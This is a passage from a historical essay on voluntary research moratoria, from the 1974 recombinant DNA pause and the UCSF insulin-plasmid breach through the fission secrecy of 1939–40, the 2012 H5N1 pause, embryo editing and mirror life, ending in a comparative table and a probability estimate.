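The panel on animal viruses, which dealt with the Type 2 experiments, also wanted to get back to work. All but one of its members signed a one-page statement that most of these experiments could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumor viruses of moderate risk. The other member, Andrew Lewis, wrote his own page because he wanted to wait until biologists also had carriers for the DNA that were safe in theory. A day later the panel came closer to his view and endorsed both kinds of protection for putting viral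 DNA into bacteria.

Sydney Brenner had done much to make that compromise attractive. He led a session on "biological containment", which meant using plasmids, viruses and other carriers that could not survive outside the laboratory. A group of lambda specialists stayed up that night and had designed a safer virus on paper by morning. Biologists who had been arguing about whether the danger was real could now agree on a way to reduce it and resume work.

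On Wednesday the participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, helped write it. The group did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision. The letter set no date for this, and the participants had already waited seven months. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

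That evening's session on the law made a stronger impression. According to Time, the lawyers warned that a technician hurt in an accident might sue the head of the laboratory. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists they were "not competent to judge" whether the benefits justified the risks, because society should decide that. Roger Dworkin suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson thinks these talks made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started.

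The organizers worked through the night on a statement. On Thursday morning Brenner proposed testing opinion on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Hands went up, and Berg declared an overwhelming consensus. According to Fredrickson, the relief was obvious.

The participants then spent the rest of the morning arguing about the safeguards. The first lunch bell had rung by the time Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested loudly that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Witnesses counted four or five hands against the statement, and Fredrickson names five opponents: Lederberg, Watson, Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of Paris.

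Lederberg and Watson had objected to restrictions, and Cohen was complaining about the procedure, so they were hardly calling for a longer pause. If the organizers had asked for another seven months with no date, they would probably have lost the support of at least one signer of the original letter, and perhaps of many people who had waited mainly because they expected an answer in February.

### Restraint with rules

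The day after the conference, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The rules sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with different safety precautions. Scientists could put frog genes into bacteria with fairly simple precautions, while work with cancer-causing genes needed a much more secure laboratory. Some plasmid experiments involving antibiotic resistance remained off limits.

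The NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They specified what kind of laboratory each experiment required and which plasmids biologists could use in it. The committee had to approve any new plasmid, and the NIH director had to certify it. The lead scientist on each project had to train staff and report safety problems in writing.

Biologists who depended on the NIH now risked losing funding if they broke the guidelines. Companies didn't face that risk because the guidelines covered only NIH-funded research, though Cook-Deegan writes that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily.

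Local politicians could also restrict the research. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, voted to halt recombinant DNA experiments for three months while a board of residents studied them. The board, which included a nun and an engineer, heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The council did not lift the ban until early 1977, more than six months after it began. A laboratory that relied on the announced length to decide whether it could wait would have badly underestimated the delay.

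Members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills on the subject by 1978, but none became law. One bill proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for people who broke the NIH rules.

The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. By then, American biologists had accepted some limits on this work for almost four and a half years, counting the pause. Cook-Deegan knows of only two violations of the NIH rules. One was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in 1977. The other came in 1980, after the rules had eased, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

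Even open skeptics seem to have obeyed. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School helped write the guidelines but thought the dangers were "imaginary". In 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. His grants for recombinant DNA work were on hold for five months while Harvard and the NIH investigated. They concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules.

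So scientists will accept a long restraint under some conditions. But the rules still allowed biologists with the right laboratories to do most experiments. Each month under the rules therefore delayed their work less than a month of complete prohibition would have, and they could lose their grants for breaking the rules. We learn less from this about how long they would have kept waiting if the experiments had been completely prohibited and nobody could have punished them for starting.

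### The patent and the company

Meanwhile, the prospect of profit was making delay more costly, and the signers had barely discussed it. On 20 May 1974 *The New York Times* reported the frog experiment, and Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, saw how valuable the method could be. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated too, but Reimers persuaded him that the university should not leave all the profits to industry. Cohen filed an invention disclosure with Stanford on 24 June, about three weeks before the press conference that began the pause.

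Stanford applied for the patent in November 1974, just before the filing deadline. Reimers knew this might look bad, since Cohen and Boyer had both signed the letter. He assured the NIH that Stanford would use the patent carefully to prevent misuse, but admitted that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint.

For the patent application, Stanford's lawyer asked the cloning papers' coauthors to sign statements that they were not inventors. John Morrow and Robert Helling refused. In January 1975 Morrow asked how Cohen and Boyer could patent methods developed mainly with NIH money. Yi describes discussions at Stanford the next month about how the university could seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". One option was to abandon the application. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would distract people from safety at Asilomar, and few participants learned of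 it there. When Helling asked Cohen about the patent at the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it.

Berg was probably right to worry. Biologists already suspected the Americans of using the pause to protect their lead, and news of a patent would have given them more reason to suspect this. There is no sign that Stanford designed the pause to help its patent application. The method in the patent was already public, and the letter did not stop competitors from using it for permitted work.

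The patent office allowed most of Stanford's claims about the method on 31 March 1975, a month after the pause ended. In April 1976 Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech to make medicines by gene splicing. They soon raised $100,000 from investors to work on insulin. Diabetics then depended on insulin from cattle and pigs. Bacteria that carried the human insulin gene might provide an unlimited supply.

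Stanford also asked the NIH to review its patent policy, which led to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). Cohen had told critics in June 1976 that Stanford would require companies that licensed its patent to follow the NIH guidelines. That requirement could have extended the rules to firms that took no public money. Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled how people used the method in the races that followed.

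### The race for insulin

William Rutter's and Howard Goodman's laboratories at UCSF were trying to clone the rat insulin gene, a step toward cloning the human one. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was trying as well. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only two plasmids for experiments with mammalian DNA, one of them Cohen's pSC101. The UCSF scientists had been waiting for pBR322, a small plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that made cloning much easier.

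The NIH committee provisionally approved pBR322 in mid-January but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer called his laboratory from Miami with news of the approval, and a colleague there phoned Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's laboratory. Ullrich told Rutter he was going to use the plasmid, and Rutter agreed without checking.

Ullrich later testified that he had not known the difference between approval and certification, which is plausible. Betlach (2002), in *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory*, remembered that people kept calling her about the plasmid when she was a technician there. When she was busy she would tell them, "It's approved, it's approved!", though she knew that they needed both approval and certification. Another postdoctoral researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the plasmid too early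 when he cloned the gene for rat growth hormone, which also suggests that the confusion was real.

The work done after 4 February is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding. At a meeting that day, Ullrich and others learned that the NIH had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones, but kept growing and testing the ones they had until at least 3 March. By then they knew they had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. The university's own safety committee later found "no satisfactory explanation" for why the work had continued.

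In mid-March, Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of the NIH. Rutter later testified that he had meant to convey what had happened without creating "a need to disclose", and that he and Stetten agreed to destroy the clones. Ullrich said he destroyed them on 19 March. But Rutter and Goodman wrote in registered letters to each other that month that they had chosen to keep the purified DNA.

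By this time, Goodman was talking to companies. He contacted the drugmaker Eli Lilly on 9 March and met people from Genentech three days later. His notes from a 15 March call to Genentech include the words "Lay low. Not approved."

The NIH certified an older plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later, on 9 May, Rutter sent *Science* a paper describing the cloning of the insulin gene in pMB9. UCSF announced the success at a press conference on 23 May, and nobody mentioned pBR322.

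### How the breach came out

News of the breach spread through gossip. In May the chairman of UCSF's safety committee, David Martin, heard rumors from a technician in Rutter's laboratory. He raised the matter with his committee in June, but the members had too little detail to realize that anyone had broken the rules. In one version of the story, which Boyer heard from a reporter, somebody had accidentally created a virus that could not be killed.

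On 9 September Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called the head of the NIH office that oversaw the guidelines. According to the court record, the official first learned of the breach from that call, though Stetten had known for almost six months. Wade published his story on 30 September. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how UCSF had worked so fast when Harvard's group was taking much longer on similar experiments. The Senate held hearings in November. Investigators at UCSF and the NIH recommended no further action.

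The longest investigation came from a patent lawsuit between Eli Lilly and the university. Lilly argued that the results in *Science* had come from the forbidden plasmid. Gilbert, who had competed with UCSF in the race, compared the published DNA pieces with Ullrich's notebook and found that their ends matched. He testified that most of these matches were unlikely to happen twice. In December 1995 a federal judge accepted his analysis. The judge also found that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results, contrary to what Rutter had told the Senate. In 1997 the university was still appealing.

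Betlach thought Ullrich could have repeated the work in three weeks, because he had the materials and "worked night and day". Gilbert was also a former rival. But Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches was highly unlikely to be due to chance, so the judge's conclusion is hard to dismiss.

Wade's article appeared 238 days after the February meeting, a gap two weeks longer than the entire 1974 pause. People in at least two laboratories knew about the breach, as did a senior NIH official. So a breach in 1974 could also have stayed out of print until after Asilomar.

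The case also shows that a short wait is not enough to make scientists keep to a pause. The NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July 1977, about five months after the laboratory learned that it had to stop. Biologists had waited longer in 1974. But the laboratory was now close to a famous result, and a month's delay might decide who got the patent and the company shares. Its researchers had little reason to fear the plasmid, since its designers thought it was safer than the ones the NIH allowed, a view that later tests supported. In terms of the formula, c had risen and H had fallen, so even a small T was too much.

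Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a stricter law if the breach had become public in the spring of 1977. That risk gave the people involved a strong reason to keep quiet. The threat of new laws can discourage scientists from breaking a rule, but it also makes it harder to admit a breach after one has happened.

Genentech found a legal way to save time. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, and Boyer did not want to work in one. In February 1977 he arranged for chemists at the City of Hope Hospital near Los Angeles to build an artificial insulin gene. The NIH's strictest rules dealt with unknown pieces of natural DNA, so they did not apply to the artificial gene. Arthur Riggs, who led the work there, later said the controversy had influenced the change of plan. The team had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978. According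 to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), the insulin became the first commercial health care product made with recombinant DNA.

The rules therefore slowed some laboratories and pushed another toward a different method. If the pause had covered every method of making insulin, Genentech would have had to either wait or break it, and the company would have run out of money during an indefinite wait.

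### Regrets

Some signers came to regret starting the moratorium. Watson called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter, and described the moratorium as "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of. According to Distillations, he was already unhappy about the halt when the Asilomar conference met, so a few more months would probably not have improved his opinion of it.

Berg was more ambivalent. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. He said it had been the right thing to do "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again. He wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues. The hearings, the proposed laws and the attacks from activists had worn him out, and he seems to have regretted them more than the seven months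 of waiting.

The hazards turned out to be slight. In 1977 scientists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain stretches called introns, which a cell must cut out of its working copy before it can make a protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a natural human or frog gene was unlikely to work in them. These findings helped persuade the NIH to relax its rules. In 1991 Fredrickson noted that none of the feared disasters had happened.

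He also argued that nobody should judge the decision by this fact or by how useful the method proved to be, because the signers could not have known either in 1974. He was mostly right. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has not necessarily wasted the money.

But some of the reassuring evidence existed by February 1975. Anderson and another British scientist presented experiments at Asilomar that suggested K12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, and Novick's panel had made calculations about the risk. Fredrickson admits that the participants moved too fast to think about them properly. They might have written milder rules if they had taken another day or two.

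The argument from ignorance is also a better justification for the pause than for the rules. Delaying a handful of experiments by seven months was a small sacrifice to guard against a danger that nobody understood. By 1977 biologists understood the danger better and the rules were affecting many more laboratories, but the NIH didn't loosen the rules until the end of 1978.

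## What happened when other scientists asked colleagues to stop?

Some signers of the 1974 letter were practitioners, the field was small, and the wait that followed lasted about seven months. We can't tell from this case alone which of these conditions mattered, because all three were present. Other appeals met only some of them. The oldest, which Time compared with the 1974 letter, was an attempt by a handful of physicists in 1939 to keep atomic data out of print.

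### Fission, 1939

In early 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had no job or home. He had been thinking for more than five years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atom's nucleus, releasing more neutrons that break up other nuclei. In 1935 he had suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews, reports that the leading British physicists received him coolly. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

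In January 1939 Szilard learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Uranium could sustain a chain reaction if each split released enough neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard remembered that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

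On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. Szilard explained that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject and said he would send a cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed Szilard had given up the idea, and in March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

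By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. After a long argument, Fermi accepted the majority's decision and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan was better than the 1974 letter in one respect, because physicists who kept quiet would still get credit eventually. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the secret, but agreed to help.

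Joliot's team replied on about 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". An American news service had already reported that a group in Washington had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that these were harmless delayed neutrons, released some seconds after the split, and that the Washington group had promised to hold back future papers. Joliot cabled that he would publish. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official history, usually called the Smyth Report, attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's account is probably better, because he had the cables themselves.

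Joliot had other reasons to refuse besides the news report. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power. He and his colleagues also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such a pact. As far as they knew, the only people behind it were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. Weart suggests they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

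According to Weart, only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment. Two laboratories can reach an agreement easily, but either can also break it alone. In the assurance game described earlier, a laboratory with a single rival needs to be only two-thirds sure that the rival will wait before it waits too. The French had little reason to be even that sure, since they had received only one letter from Fermi, from which they learned that they had a competitor but nothing about restraint.

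With no agreement to stop, Joliot's team published an estimate on 22 April that each split uranium nucleus releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government about uranium, George Thomson did the same in Britain, and both countries began official research.

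### Fission, 1940

Szilard tried again the next year, starting with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print it. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He had written to the government's uranium committee that a physicist who had not yet made a name should get some compensation for keeping quiet, perhaps extra salary. The committee did nothing, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

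Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping this secret too, but George Pegram, who looked after the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi not to publish. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

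Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up the arrangement that finally covered the whole country. Around the beginning of June 1940, he got himself put in charge of a small committee at the National Research Council and began writing to the editors of scientific journals, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let the harmless papers through and held the rest, which he told the editors he expected to publish eventually with their original dates. That same month, two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward making plutonium because they had not seen its connection to fission. The protests that followed, some from Britain, helped Breit's case.

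The Smyth Report praises American scientists for "their complete cooperation" with a purely voluntary scheme. Like the claim that biologists universally observed the 1974 pause, this comes from an interested party, but it is easier to believe. A physicist could break the scheme only by publishing in a journal that other physicists read, while a biologist could hide a breach of the 1974 pause in a freezer.

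Much had changed since Joliot's refusal. French scientists, the rivals who had mattered most in 1939, had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out. By June German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Breit also needed only a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory. The physicists could carry on with their experiments. They gave up prompt credit, which scientists do care about, but the work went faster than ever once the government began to pay for it. The episode is therefore a rather poor precedent for stopping research.

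### Bird flu, 2012

By late 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so critics feared that someone might use the virus as a weapon or let it escape. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), on 20 December 2011 the United States government asked *Nature* and *Science* to print the studies' main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat them.

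A month later the two teams announced a voluntary 60-day pause. Their statement, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012), had thirty-nine signers from several countries. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the signers agreed not to try to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals or to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

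This list of signers came much closer than the 1974 letter's to including all the people who would otherwise have done the experiments. Both laboratories that had made the viruses signed, so neither had to worry that the other would use the pause to get ahead. Other flu specialists who might have tried to catch up also signed.

But the signers were hardly frightened of their own viruses. Fouchier acknowledged in an interview that they were worried the government might stop the research, and said it was "a pity that it has come to this", according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The letter was therefore a poor signal that H5N1 research was dangerous, even though pausing meant giving up work. It was a better signal that the signers would keep their promise, since breaking it would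 have brought on the government action they feared. Biologists in 1974 had the same kind of worry, but Berg, at least, also thought the experiments might hurt someone.

The directors of the American NIH, and of the institute within it that had sponsored both studies, praised the decision to pause. Neither man seems to have threatened anyone, though a flu researcher with an NIH grant could presumably see that breaking the pause might put that funding at risk.

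The pause was due to end on 20 March 2012 but lasted until January 2013. In October 2012, three of the leading signers were still waiting and had to argue for permission to end it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka's *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) shows that it was taking so long because governments had come to different conclusions about safety. Canada's public health agency wanted viruses that could spread efficiently between people to be kept in laboratories of the highest security level, while Dutch advisers thought the somewhat lower level at Rotterdam was good enough.

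The researchers waited about six times as long as they had promised. This counts against the idea that a pause holds only if it is short, but both laboratories had finished their main experiments before they stopped, so they had already made the first discovery, which brings most of the credit. A seven-month delay before that discovery would have been a greater loss to them than a year's delay after it. There is also no public record of anyone inspecting the laboratories, so the evidence that they all complied is again mostly that nobody reported a breach.

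The signers ended the pause themselves. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), they wrote that its aims had been met in some countries and were "close to being met in others". Those aims were to explain the benefits of the research, describe the safety measures and give governments time to review their policies. They did not include finding out whether the experiments were safe. In October 2014, the US government suspended funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous. In *On Asilomars* (2015), published by Stanford Law School, the law professor Hank Greely points out that scientists did not impose that halt on themselves.

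### Edited babies, 2015 to 2019

Changing the DNA of a human embryo became much easier after 2012 because of CRISPR, a method that biologists adapted from the defenses of bacteria. A short piece of RNA leads a protein to a chosen stretch of DNA, the protein cuts it, and the DNA changes when the cell repairs the cut. Researchers need only a new piece of RNA for each target, whereas older methods required them to design a new protein. Any change made in an embryo can end up in the eggs or sperm of the person it becomes, and so in that person's children.

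Eighteen people discussed editing human embryos at a one-day meeting in Napa, California, in January 2015. Two appeals followed that spring, according to Guttinger's *Trust in Science* (2017). In one, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and his colleagues asked scientists to "strongly discourage" attempts to edit embryos that would become children. In December, almost 500 people attended an international summit in Washington. Its organizers agreed unanimously that making genetically modified children would be "irresponsible" without knowing that it was safe, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019).

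That wording had the same weakness as the 1974 letter, because a scientist who believed his own method was safe enough could tell himself that the warning did not apply to him. There was also no conference a few months away that he could expect to reach a decision, so a scientist who wanted to be first had no date to wait for.

In November 2018, more than three and a half years after the first appeals to stop, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui presented his work at a meeting in Hong Kong (Funk's *Top Scientists Call for Moratorium Blocking Gene-Edited Babies* (2019) shows him on stage). He had edited human embryos, and twin girls had been born from them. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

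Eighteen people from seven countries responded with a stronger appeal in *Nature* in March 2019. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) called for a global moratorium on the birth of gene-edited children and suggested that five years might be appropriate. The list of signers looks full of practitioners. Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier had helped to develop CRISPR, and David Liu and Keith Joung had improved it. Jinsong Li, Luigi Naldini and Wensheng Wei also worked on gene editing or gene therapy. Most of the other eleven were ethicists or senior scientists from other fields, including Paul Berg, then in his nineties.

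Those seven knew how to edit DNA, but none of them is known to have been planning to make a gene-edited baby, which also takes embryos, a fertility clinic and willing parents. It is as if the makers of restriction enzymes had signed the 1974 letter and the virologists had not. Stanley Cohen could choose whom to send pSC101, but the seven couldn't restrict access to their editing tool because laboratories all over the world already had it.

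The leading scientists were also divided. Jennifer Doudna, who had developed CRISPR with Charpentier, did not sign. In the same issue of *Nature*, the heads of several science academies set out their plans for dealing with embryo editing but did not mention a moratorium, as the journalist Jon Cohen (2019) noted in *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists*. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that the NIH backed the call and that other groups were looking into using the technology to enhance people. The NIH could withhold money from American scientists, but this did not restrain a scientist in China or a private clinic that had never applied for NIH funding.

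Guttinger thinks the 1970s method could not have worked for embryo editing, even with perfect compliance. That method relied on keeping research separate from use. Biologists could study a possibly dangerous bacterium inside a secure laboratory and relax the rules if it proved harmless. He compares this with the ban on using phones during takeoff, which aviation authorities could lift after tests on airplanes without passengers. Embryo editing can't be fully tested this way. Researchers can check an edited embryo for unwanted cuts, but they can't learn how the change affects an adult until someone has grown up with it. A pause that lasts until scientists know the method is safe might therefore never end, or might end because someone lost patience.

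Berg had expected some of this, though he still signed the 2019 appeal. Around 2000, he wrote that the Asilomar model "would not succeed today to the extent it did 25 years ago", in a passage reprinted in Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*. He said newer technologies involved money and ethical and religious conflicts, while the scientists of 1975 had settled their question before a lasting opposition could form.

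Governments have since relied more on law. Asimov, a biotechnology company, says more than seventy countries have outlawed such editing. Japan's parliament passed a law against edited babies in July 2026, according to *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would be an ordinary bacterium with every such molecule reversed.

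For a while many biologists wanted to make mirror bacteria. In February 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and mirror bacteria were a favorite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes (2026) in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The NSF then awarded about three million dollars to a group that proposed to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. German and Chinese funders also paid for work on mirror biology.

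No immunologists attended the 2019 meeting. Around that time, Kevin Esvelt of MIT began to suspect that an escaped mirror bacterium might cause unstoppable infections. In February 2022 he took the idea to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other specialists with the same hope. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, whose molecules are reversed. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat it.

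In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, titled *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. They wanted a ban on research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and they asked funders to announce that they would not support such research. They also recommended stopping anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on the smaller mirror molecules that chemists study as possible drugs, and they wanted most work on artificial cells to continue. The ban would have no end date and would last unless compelling evidence appeared that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

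Some of the signers were asking for a ban on work they had wanted to do, and they gave up more than anyone who signed in 1974 is known to have given up, except perhaps Berg. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared the NSF grant for mirror cells, and both she and the biochemist Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life. Glass said he began to feel ill as he went through the arguments, because his work of the past twenty years might have been leading to a catastrophe. But the sacrifice was limited, since Glass can go on building ordinary artificial cells, just as Hogness could go on cloning fruit-fly genes.

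The signers also gave up something they thought was at least ten years away, the ability to make mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, estimates ten to thirty years. In terms of the earlier formula, the wait T has no end, but c, what the signers lose each month by waiting, is close to zero because no laboratory could make mirror life this year anyway. That makes it easy to comply now. The insulin race at UCSF showed that c can be much higher when a result is a few weeks away.

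By 2026 the warning had won a good deal of support. UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large private funders have said they will not fund work leading to a mirror microbe. *Danger in the mirror* (The Biologist, 2026) reports that the signers believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. That may well be true, but nobody could have succeeded by now anyway, so it is little evidence of whether scientists would keep to the ban.

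Scientists now disagree about the steps toward a mirror cell, above all building a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and they are hard to build because each consists of more than fifty proteins and several long strands of RNA. Adamala would stop short of building a mirror ribosome because she thinks the rest of the path to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, disagrees. He thinks mirror ribosomes could be a better way to make drugs, and that they are a long way from a living organism.

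Zhu's position resembles Stanley Cohen's in April 1974. Both men worked with tools that a broad ban would have taken away, and both argued for a narrower one. Cohen signed after Berg's group changed its text. Zhu did not sign the *Science* warning, and a line drawn at the ribosome would leave at least one laboratory with the relevant skills outside the agreement. A line drawn later would probably get wider support, but BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) quotes Sebastian Oehm, one of the signers, warning against drawing it "just before the final bad outcome", where a small breach would be enough for disaster.

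Other scientists doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, argues that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Researchers can test part of his argument with mirror molecules, without making a living organism. But the final test would require a mirror bacterium, the same difficulty Watson complained of at Asilomar.

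Few of the people who want a ban expect scientists' restraint to be enough. Signers writing for Think Global Health called for governments to turn it into lasting policy. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some scientists may pursue mirror life despite the risks, because they reject the warnings or think they can control the result. They want the United States to begin with China, and to commit to not making mirror life even if it suspects that others are. They also note there may be few early signs of an attempt. A single breach of the 1974 moratorium would most likely have harmed nobody, but if the signers are right, a single breach with mirror life could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

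### Comparing the appeals

The table gives fission two rows, because the attempts of 1939 and 1940 ended so differently.

| Appeal | Practitioners among the signers | Size of field | Length | Funder backing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes, though most gave up little | Perhaps a few dozen laboratories | 224 days | Endorsed, hardly enforced | No known breach |
| Fission papers, 1939 | Szilard and, reluctantly, Fermi, but not the Paris group | Two groups for the key experiment | No end date | None | Collapsed in April 1939 |
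| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes, with journal editors | American fission researchers | No end date, tied to the war | Government left it to the physicists | Held from about June 1940 |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | Yes, both leading laboratories | Small, with 39 signers | 60 days planned, about a year in fact | NIH praised it | No known breach, and the signers ended it |
| Edited babies, 2015 and 2019 | Toolmakers, but nobody known to be planning a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | No date in 2015, about five years proposed in 2019 | NIH backed the 2019 call | He ignored the 2015 appeal |
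| Mirror life, 2024 | Yes, including people with a grant to build it | Small, but spread over several countries | No end date | Several funders refuse to pay | Untested |

The practitioner condition fits these cases best, if it means that the people most likely to go ahead have agreed to stop. Most of them had agreed in 1940 and 2012, and no important rival is known to have refused in 1974. In 1939 the only important rival refused, and the 2015 appeal did not bind He Jiankui. Having some practitioners on the list was not enough in 1939, when Szilard and Fermi were both doing the experiments themselves.

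A small field helps less than the 1974 case suggests. The request made in the smallest field in the table failed fastest. A small field probably makes it possible to get everyone's agreement, which would have been hopeless with every fertility clinic in the world, but someone still has to get it. Szilard needed only one more laboratory to agree, but he sent its leader a letter saying that a cable might follow.

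The evidence is mixed on whether scientists are more likely to keep to a shorter pause. The flu researchers waited much longer than they had planned, and the physicists withheld their papers with no end date. Both groups had already done the work or could continue it, so they gave up less than the length of the wait suggests. He Jiankui would have had to give up the achievement itself, for a period that nobody had defined. The length of a pause may matter only because it adds to what scientists have to give up.

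Funders made less difference than one might expect. Breit's scheme worked without government involvement, and the NIH's support for the 2019 call could not influence the people most likely to ignore it. NIH support may have mattered more in 2012, because the agency had funded both of the studies that caused the controversy.

None of this proves much. Suppose that practitioners, small fields, short pauses and funders' support have no effect at all, and that each is present or absent in a given case like the toss of a coin. Leave out mirror life, which has no result yet, and count fission once, as a failure. That leaves four results. The chance that one particular condition matches all four by luck is (1/2)^4 = 1/16, and the chance that at least one of the four conditions does is

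1 − (15/16)^4 ≈ 23 percent.

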